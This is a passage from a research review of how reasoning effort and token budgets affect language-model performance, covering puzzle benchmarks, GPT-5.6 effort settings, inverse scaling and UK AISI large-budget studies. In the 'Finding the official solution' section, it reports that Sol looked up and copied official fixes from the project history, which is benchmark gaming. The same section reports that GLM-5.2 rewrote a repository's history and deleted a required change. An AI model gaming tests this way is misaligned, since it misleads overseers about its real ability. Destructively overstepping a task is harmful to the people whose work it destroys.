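Shojaee and colleagues had tested a version of this idea by running DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, so that it always chose its most probable next token. It failed slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not accumulating errors, since a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle before its first mistake but fewer than 50 into the 12-disk puzzle. This is harder to explain with a constant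 error rate per move, so the rate evidently depends on the size of the puzzle as well.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together had trouble from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth in legal moves that brought them no closer to a solution.

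River Crossing turned out very differently. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the model has to search for a solution, because a long puzzle with an easy pattern can be easier than a short one with few valid solutions.

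Asking a model for less at a time can help if it also has instructions for each step. In *LEAD* (2026), models received the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, even though each move was easy. It improved when models were given only the current position and asked for only the next move. A model that works this way can't be misled by its own earlier reasoning, although a wrong move still leaves it in a wrong position.

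### Newer models and programs

Newer models fail on long puzzles too. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small versions but dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy.

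They argue that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually, and conclude that the models rely on fragile shortcuts. But they also give a formula for the Tower of Hanoi in which the chance of success is p^L, where p is the chance of getting one move right and L is the number of moves. Because L doubles with each added disk, the formula predicts a sharp drop even for a model that follows the correct procedure and occasionally slips. Any solver that makes mistakes will fail on a long enough puzzle, so a collapse is weak evidence about how it reasons. It would be more informative to measure how far the collapse moves from one generation of models to the next. The newest models in this test date from 2025, so it can't show the limits of late-2026 models.

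Models can fail on long problems even when every earlier step is correct. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, they gave the model all the correct earlier terms and new data from which to find the next one. The model had to work out what the earlier terms contributed to the data and cancel it, so each step took more calculation than the last. Accuracy on the next step collapsed as the number of earlier terms grew, sooner in small models than in frontier ones.

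Letting the models write and run programs prevented the collapse in both small and frontier models. The question already contained all the information the models needed, so the programs added only reliable calculation. Lawsen had seen a similar result when he asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Most attempts succeeded with fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training.

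Shojaee and colleagues object that using such tools is no evidence of reasoning, and compare it to a student using software in an exam on integration. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do unaided. But someone who just wants the answer can replace a huge amount of thinking time with a short program, which may also remove most of the difference between a small model and a large one. The model still has to work out which program to write, but even a small model may be able to do that for a familiar puzzle.

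### Small networks that repeat their calculations

A model can also take more steps in sequence without writing any text, by passing its results through the same layers again. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, presented in *Less is More* in October 2025, does this with only 7 million parameters. Its network has just two layers, but it takes many steps in sequence by repeatedly revising a draft answer and a working memory, both stored as numbers.

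The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, each of which is thousands of times larger. So repeated computation can make up for an enormous difference in size on a narrow task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because the Tiny Recursive Model trains on a single kind of puzzle and can do nothing else, while the large models use the same parameters for many tasks, such as translation and writing software. Some of the small model's advantage must come from its specialised training, and a large model with the same training might do better still.

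BDH-CQ, a model that the company Pathway announced in August 2026, uses a similar idea. It has 150 million parameters and reasons in its internal memory instead of in text. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* gives Pathway's figures for the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two tries allowed on each. BDH-CQ solved 29.5% at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, solved 34.2% at $0.008. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% to 98%, at $0.50 to $0.60.

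BDH-CQ is therefore very good value at low scores. The best models cost roughly 800 times as much per puzzle and solve more than three times as many. To find out whether more thinking time could close the gap in scores, Pathway would have to run BDH-CQ at 50 cents per puzzle and see whether its score kept rising.

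## The same model at low and high reasoning effort

Reasoning-effort settings make this kind of test easy because they let researchers compare the same model at different settings. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026 in three sizes (Luna, Terra and Sol, from smallest to largest), each with five or six effort settings. Raschka loosely matches the sizes to training compute and the settings to test-time compute, so researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed.

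Thinking time varies widely across the effort settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *GPT-5.6 Sol* that Sol takes 1.9 seconds to start its answer without reasoning, 3.4 at low effort, 8.5 at high, 18.7 at xhigh and 46.0 at max. Subtracting the wait without reasoning leaves about 1.6 seconds of thinking at low and 44 at max, or 28 times as much. A further setting, ultra, adds parallel scaling by running four agents side by side by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

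### How a model learns to think more or less

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) summarise the published methods for controlling reasoning effort in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* The simplest, used in Alibaba's Qwen3, interrupts the model's reasoning at a token limit, much as s1's developers did. Other methods train the model to regulate its own reasoning. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a problem's token budget. DeepSeek trained several specialised models with different length penalties and distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Thinking Machines Lab gave Inkling an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalised it for every token.

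A per-token penalty on the reward teaches a model when more thinking is worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each token reduces the reward by 0.00001. Another 10,000 tokens then reduce it by 0.1, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. If the penalty at high effort is a tenth as large, the threshold falls to one percentage point.

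Training of this kind rewards good results on average, so a model may still fail at high effort on some problems it can solve at low effort. Because the methods differ, "high" may mean far more thinking in one model than in another.

### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Sun and colleagues tested the three GPT-5.6 models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and four models with downloadable parameters: Kimi K3, Inkling, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. At every setting, each model answered the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times and the 198 questions of GPQA four times. Each model also made one attempt as an agent at each of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software issues from SWE-Bench Pro. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they stopped at the xhigh setting because max was too expensive.

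On AIME, seven of the eight models scored higher overall at their top setting than at their lowest reasoning setting. Kimi K3 rose from 65.7% to 90.7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the exception, fell from 96.3% to 95.3%.

Turning reasoning off had very different effects on different tasks. Terra's AIME score fell from 89.7% at low effort to 7.3% without reasoning, but Inkling scored higher on the terminal tasks without reasoning (42.7%) than at max effort (37.1%). For an agent, turning reasoning off may increase another kind of thinking, because the agent can make more calls to the model. In one set of tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it needed an average of 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

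The totals also don't show which tasks a model solved at lower effort but failed at higher effort. Between high and xhigh, Sol gained five Terminal-Bench tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

Chance alone could produce such losses. If an agent solves a task half the time at either setting, it will succeed at high and fail at xhigh in a quarter of comparisons. Twenty-six such tasks would produce a combined 13 gains and losses on average, as many as Sol had. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that single runs are noisy and report that reversals occur at about the rate chance would produce. They don't claim that higher effort lowers the probability of solving any particular task.

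They also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at every setting. A task counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But even under this test, a task can easily be lost by chance. If a model solves a task in a quarter of its attempts at both settings, there is a 22% chance that at least one of four runs succeeds at the lower setting and all four fail at the higher.

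Some of the losses at high effort may also be due to the agent running out of time or money. Terminal-Bench has time limits, and Sun and colleagues counted any SWE-Bench Pro run that cost more than $5 as a failure. Longer runs are more likely to exceed these limits.

The evidence on wasted compute is stronger, because costs are much less noisy than successes. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. The number of calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and each call processed the growing record of earlier steps. Sun and colleagues compare the setting to a fixed multiplier on computation, because the models did not use less of it when a task turned out to be easy.

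The models also did not consistently beat a random choice when they picked an effort level in advance from the task description. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and try again at the highest only if a checker rejected the result. The success rate of this approach matched or exceeded that of a single attempt at the highest setting for every model on every benchmark, though it allowed a second attempt. On DeepSWE, Sol solved 76.8% of tasks this way for $3.80 each, compared with 79.9% for $6.04 each with up to two attempts at xhigh.

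### Finding the official solution

Some of the gain from higher effort came from looking up answers. The software projects in SWE-Bench Pro included their full history, which contained the official fix for each issue. Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. In one xhigh run, Sol had already repaired the code when it found the official fix and copied it over its own work. That run cost $1.00. Without reasoning, Sol solved the same task for $0.19 and never looked at the fix.

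Sun and colleagues then removed the project history and blocked most internet access. Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, exactly its score at low effort. Averaged across their figures for all eight models, the gain from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest was 26 points in the original version but only 8 in the corrected one. With 44 tasks and single runs, this average is more trustworthy than any one model's result. Blocking the internet may also have hindered some legitimate work, but most of the apparent benefit of thinking longer on this benchmark seems to have come from retrieval.

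At higher effort, the agents also spent more of their time checking their work, on both the tasks they solved and the tasks they failed. But a model's own checks can miss what the test requires. On a task to clean up a software repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At max effort it checked its work more, but failed because it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a change that the test required it to keep.

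DeepSWE gives better evidence that extra thinking itself helps. According to the research group Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and the agents have no internet access, so they can't look up an official fix. With up to two attempts per task, Luna solved 2.8% of the tasks at low effort and 70.6% at xhigh.

On long software tasks, Luna benefits far more from one long attempt than from many short ones. By Sun and colleagues' figures, a single xhigh attempt solved about 55% of tasks and cost about $0.30, as much as some 20 attempts at low effort. Four low-effort attempts per task solved 5 of the 113 tasks, or 4.4%. Each further attempt solves fewer new tasks than the one before, so 20 attempts would solve at most about 17%, even with a perfect checker. This estimate rests on very few successes, but the difference is large.

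### When longer thinking hurts or does nothing

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) presents tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. One type adds irrelevant details to an easy counting question. For example, the question might say that someone has an apple and an orange, and that there is a certain probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, then ask how many fruits they have. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to be distracted as they reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, they gave less weight to hours of study, a sensible predictor, and more to features that only seemed relevant. Giving the models worked examples largely corrected this.

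These tasks show how longer thinking can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to expose failures. A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to find a mistake, but also more chances to abandon a good first answer.

In *CaveBench* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues found that more thinking can help one model and hurt another on the same questions. In each question, a model sees seven images from inside an apparatus and must work out what someone outside did to the apparatus at each of six steps. For instance, it might infer how a closed vehicle moved from the way balloons and pendulums swing inside. An answer counts as correct only if all six steps are right. On 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model than the Sol in Sun and colleagues' tests, rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell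 from 15.5% to 8.0%.

Gemini's drop, from 31 correct answers to 16, is larger than chance would usually produce. Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can draw a model's attention to more details in the images without ensuring it interprets them correctly. If so, the weaker model had more wrong observations to reason from. Results for single scenes, with ten questions each, are much less reliable. Sol went from four correct answers to ten on one set of pendulum questions, and from seven to five on questions about stress patterns in a transparent material.

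Extra thinking may also fail because the model doesn't have the information it needs. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank the same 100 American stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. The models saw price and trading statistics, news, or news with names removed. A fixed rule then bet on the ten highest-ranked stocks and against the ten lowest. None of the nine comparisons between low effort and little or no reasoning showed a reliable gain in returns after trading costs.

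The margins of error were wide enough to include sizeable gains and losses, so the nine tests don't prove that reasoning has no effect. They hardly tested the effect for GPT-5.6 Luna, which used only about 92 reasoning tokens per task at low effort, though each task required ranking 25 stocks. DeepSeek's model used far more, averaging about 22,000 tokens per task across its three reasoning settings, and its returns still did not rise steadily with effort. When Chen and Wang repeated one test three times on 48 of the days, DeepSeek's returns were 0.09 percentage points a day lower at the low setting than with no reasoning.

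Designing a trading strategy gave a similar result. *Quant-Arena* (2026) tested nine models in 38 combinations of model and effort. Only three models did best at their highest setting, and we would expect about two to do so if effort made no difference. Terra's scores varied by 14.5 points across settings, nearly as much as the 18.8-point gap between the best and worst models at top effort. Future stock prices are hard to predict from public information, and more reasoning can't extract a signal that isn't in the data.

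Thinking longer also has limits on questions of fact, since a model that never learned a minor politician's birthplace can't work it out. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found that longer reasoning did not consistently make models more accurate on such questions, and often led them to give more false answers. When false answers became rarer, it was often because the model declined to answer after thinking more, not because it recalled more facts. Thinking can still help when a model knows related facts that help it recall the answer or rule out alternatives. This may be why more effort raises scores on GPQA, which gives four possible answers to each question.

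### Keeping earlier thoughts

Models also waste thinking time when they have to redo earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules a player must discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares results from two harnesses, which are the software that passes the game to the model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max effort. The test at max effort cost $26,000. The other harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With it, Astra scored between 97% and 100% at every setting, including 99.9% at high effort for $19,000.

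OpenAI had already found that similar changes roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and that condensing the history led it to write fewer tokens. In the standard harness, Astra probably needed high effort partly to rediscover what it had already worked out. The steep rise in its score with effort therefore reflects the harness as well as the value of thinking. An apparent ceiling can also be misleading, since the same model went from 62.7% to almost 100% when its earlier thoughts remained available.

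### The small model at high effort and the large one at low

The GPT-5.6 family allows a direct comparison between size and thinking time. The table gives Sun and colleagues' scores for the smallest and largest models, in percent. On DeepSWE, the models could make a second attempt after a failure.

| Benchmark | Luna, low | Luna, xhigh | Sol, low | Sol, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
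| GPQA | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 47.7 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| DeepSWE | 2.8 | 70.6 | 59.6 | 79.9 |

On these five tests, Luna, the smaller model, does roughly as well at xhigh reasoning effort as Sol, the larger one, does at low. They score the same on AIME and within about a point of each other on GPQA, and Luna is one task behind on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. Luna is 11 points ahead on DeepSWE. It is noticeably behind only on Terminal-Bench, where it solved 63 tasks to Sol's 68, and that gap could be chance because the results come from single runs.

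The difference between the two sizes also shrinks as effort rises, from 21 points to 3 on AIME and from 27 to 11 on Terminal-Bench. On AIME, Sol has little room to improve, so the difference shrinks as Luna's score rises. That can't explain the change on DeepSWE, where the difference falls from 57 points to 9 and Sol remains well short of 100%. Luna gains more from thinking than Sol does there, the opposite of what we would expect if better models always made better use of extra time. A small model may have more to gain when its low setting stops it far too early.

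But Luna at xhigh is behind Sol at xhigh on all five tests. Extra time makes up for the difference in size only when the larger model doesn't get the same extra time.

The exchange rate between model size and reasoning effort is harder to determine. On DeepSWE, Luna at xhigh cost $0.43 per task and Sol at low cost $1.69, so the smaller model scored higher at about a quarter of the price. However, Sun and colleagues used recent prices, and OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, as Simon Willison reported in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). If their figures include the cut, the same Luna runs would have cost about $2.10 at the launch price, more than Sol at low effort. A price cut can thus change the exchange rate in dollars fivefold without changing either model's score. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, so we can't calculate the rate in operations.

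At the launch prices, the small model, Luna, was already good value on broader tests. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Luna at max effort scored 51 at $0.21 per task, compared with 55 at $0.55 for Terra and 59 at $1.04 for Sol, also at max effort (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026). From a similar chart for coding, Raschka judged that Luna at xhigh may be both better and cheaper than Sol at medium. For every setting of Terra, the middle model, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher for no more money or equally high for less (Artificial Analysis, *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost*, 2026).

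OpenAI's own comparison of the three sizes covers harder tests, and on some of them Luna is far behind.

| Test | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 92.3 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
| DeepSWE | 67.2 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 58.5 | 68.3 | 83.0 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 33.2 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| Finding details in texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 41.3 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
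| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 7.78 |

All figures are percentages. OpenAI doesn't state the effort level for most of them. If it ran all three models at or near their highest settings, as seems likely, then even with extra thinking Luna scored 25 points below Sol on the hardest mathematics and 40 below on ExploitBench. Luna may not be able to solve some of these problems within any budget that OpenAI offers. On long texts, Terra does almost as well as Sol and Luna does much worse, which suggests that Luna has a more specific weakness there. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are poor evidence about size because they depend heavily on the harness.

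These figures don't show whether Luna at its best could match Sol at low effort on the same tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol's score would have to drop about 25 points at low effort for Luna's 58.5% to match it. That is possible, since Sol's DeepSWE score was 20 points lower at low effort than at xhigh.

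## Successive frontier models given large budgets

Luna might do better on the hardest mathematics if it could think for longer than its highest effort setting allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has given successive generations of models very large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues at the institute set a budget of between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark.

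The main experiment covers three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They came out between May 2025 and March 2026, so the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all six. Each model worked on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Humanity's Last Exam asks expert questions from many disciplines. The researchers left out its multiple-choice questions, which a model could get right by guessing repeatedly. HealthBench scores replies to medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. The study also uses AISI's earlier results on two security benchmarks. Ten models attempted the first, a set of 71 short exercises, and five attempted the second, one long simulated network attack.

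The budgets count every token a model reads or writes. The model rereads its history at each call, so a budget of 10 million tokens allows far less than 10 million tokens of new thinking. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended early if a second model judged three answers in a row to be essentially the same.

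Each model made ten attempts at each task in the main experiment. In five of them, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended with the first right answer. In the other five, it received only an acknowledgement of each answer and could either submit another or stop. In both conditions, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so even the scores without feedback assume that someone can pick out the right answer afterwards. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, the scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

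### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that published tests typically allow to the largest that the study allowed. The gains are in percentage points and combine both feedback conditions. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget so that the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
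|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose only slightly, but its budget also rose by only a third. Relative to the budget increase, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curves had nearly flattened. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. With 12 problems, a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems per model, and the gain varied widely between models.

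A later post from the institute, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This looks like a contradiction, but the post measures from 1 million tokens to 10 million. For SWE-Bench Pro, that whole range lies below the 16 million tokens at which the paper starts counting. For TerminalBench, most of it lies below 7.3 million. Both of the paper's starting points are estimates for the most generous published tests, converted from limits on time or turns, and the strictest tests allow under a million tokens. So the software scores rise a good deal up to several million tokens and more slowly after that. (The post does not say whether 25% means percentage points or an increase relative to the starting score.)

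Performance plateaued most clearly on HealthBench. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times larger added a third of a point. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that a medical conversation gives a model little feedback on whether its advice was good. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, or that the grading may not detect further improvement.

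Even on HealthBench, splitting the budget among ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, where success means scoring above 0.38 out of 1. Some of this gain is probably an artefact of the grading. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, graded the replies, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24. With errors of that size, a reply that deserves 0.20 would pass the threshold about 23% of the time, and if the errors were independent, at least one of ten such replies would pass 92% of the time. Errors in the two directions don't cancel out when only the best of ten scores counts, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, so the problem is smaller than in this example.

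Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models answer again added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't told. Most of that gain came from a long series of short answers, and it took about a dozen answers to get 90% of the gain. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, with a gain of 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no reliable effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

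### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models could not, because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or because it fails less often on tasks that both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. A single success doesn't count, since it might be luck.
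- Efficiency is the number of output tokens that a model needs to solve a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within its reach.

For each benchmark, they then estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date, for tasks of average difficulty. They scaled the dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each coefficient is the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest. The coefficient for reach on FrontierMath is 0.631, a rise of 63 percentage points. The efficiency coefficients are base-10 logarithms. The one for TerminalBench is −0.174, and 10^(−0.174) is about 0.67, so the newest model needs about a third fewer tokens than the oldest. The table converts all the efficiency coefficients this way.

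| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | −32% (uncertain) | +61 |
| Security exercises | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +7% (uncertain) | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | +1 (uncertain) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Figures marked "uncertain" are statistically indistinguishable from no change. Reach increased on all six benchmarks, reliability increased on five, and newer models saved tokens on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the security exercises, the gains in reach and reliability came mostly on the harder tasks.

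The efficiency figures could be too low, because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the calculation using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings were 39% on TerminalBench, 22% on SWE-Bench Pro, 37% on HealthBench and 60% on the security exercises, while Humanity's Last Exam still showed no clear saving. FrontierMath had only four such problems, too few to analyse.

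### Could a larger budget make up the difference?

Given large budgets, newer models mostly improved on older ones by solving problems the older ones did not solve and by solving problems more reliably. If the only difference were efficiency, older models would have matched newer ones given a large enough budget.

An older model that fails a task within a large budget might still solve it with a larger one. If an older model needed four times as many tokens as a newer one for every task, a task that takes the newer model 5 million tokens would take the older one 20 million. With a cap of 10 million, the older model would seem unable to do the task, although the two models differ only in how many tokens they need.

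On the 50 TerminalBench tasks that all six models solved, the oldest model needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as the newest. Near the cap, scores rose by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in budget, so 1.6 times the budget would add about 2 points, a small part of the 25-point gap in reach. To close the whole gap at that rate, the oldest model would need roughly 500 times the budget, or 5 billion tokens per attempt. This estimate is rough because it uses the average slope of the six models and assumes that the curve never flattens. Still, the budget ratio needed to match the newest model is far from constant, at about 1.6 on the shared tasks and in the hundreds on the rest.

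The way attempts ended also suggests that a lack of tokens doesn't fully explain the failures. With feedback, 99% of failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 86% on FrontierMath ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens won't help much once a model has stopped producing new answers. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of failed attempts, 39%, ran out of budget.

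Models may benefit from starting again. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score rose from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Older models tended to gain more than newer ones on all five benchmarks, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models therefore make better use of a long attempt, and part of the older models' disadvantage comes from getting stuck. Starting again can recover some of that loss if a good checker can identify a successful attempt.

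The slopes of the curves give similar evidence. McFadyen and colleagues found the budget at which each model first solved 5% of the tasks, and measured how quickly its score rose from there. If newer models' curves were only shifted versions of older ones, they would all rise at about the same rate. Newer models' curves tended to be steeper on the security exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks, the slope had little relation to a model's age. Each correlation is based on only six models, or ten for the security exercises.

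### What the comparison leaves open

The largest changes are on FrontierMath, but they come from 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training. Without FrontierMath, the general pattern would remain, but the gains in reach would look considerably smaller.

All the models also ran in the same simple software, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. A plateau under those conditions may disappear under others, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. In these runs, each model depended on its own summaries after 130,000 tokens, so an older model that writes poor summaries would gain little from a long run even if it could reason its way to the answer. An older model might also solve a task at a budget that nobody has tried.

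The study also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since successive generations differ in their training too. Comparing two models released on the same date comes closer to isolating it. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three effort settings. The larger model has almost six times as many parameters and took nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points per additional token as the smaller model, but the smaller model gained more on τ²-bench, which tests customer service agents. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the larger model benefits more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks, although the benefit didn't always track difficulty. The two models also start from different scores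 on each test, which may partly explain why their gains differ.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's post also asks why scores rise so smoothly as budgets grow. The institute took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 security exercises, and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one with the time it would take a skilled person. The relationship was roughly a power law:

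tokens ≈ constant × (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Each increase in budget lets the models complete another group of longer tasks, so the average score climbs steadily. The post's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Under the fitted law, a 40-hour week of work should need between 230 and 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute of work, but the rule of thumb gives about a million times as many, so its estimate for a week is doubtful.

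In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model uses before succeeding at a given task falls in a fairly narrow range. In a single long run, the chance of success stays low until the model has had enough tokens to do the work, then rises quickly. By contrast, if a model makes independent attempts that each have the same small chance of success, raising the chance that at least one succeeds from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts.

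Longer tasks take more tokens because they involve more work, just as they take a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more compute on a task of fixed size. Only the second substitutes longer thinking for better thinking. If b, the exponent relating token use to task length, is 1, agents use the same number of tokens per hour of human work on long tasks as on short ones. If b is below 1, they use fewer per hour on long tasks. A model that spends 50 million tokens on a 20-hour task may not be deliberating any more carefully than one that spends 2.5 million on a one-hour task.

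The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses 228 of METR's tasks, finds that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but that the relationship changes noticeably for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only for software and security tasks, and found a lot of variation around the trend.

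### How the budget changes the measured rate of progress

If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget cuts them off first. The long simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The token budget also affects a model's time horizon, a common measure of progress. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on its security exercises at 16 minutes.

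At that budget, the horizons of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the trend line for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less. If the exchange rate were constant, a larger budget would widen the gap between older and newer models like this only if horizons rose faster and faster as compute increased, rather than levelling off.

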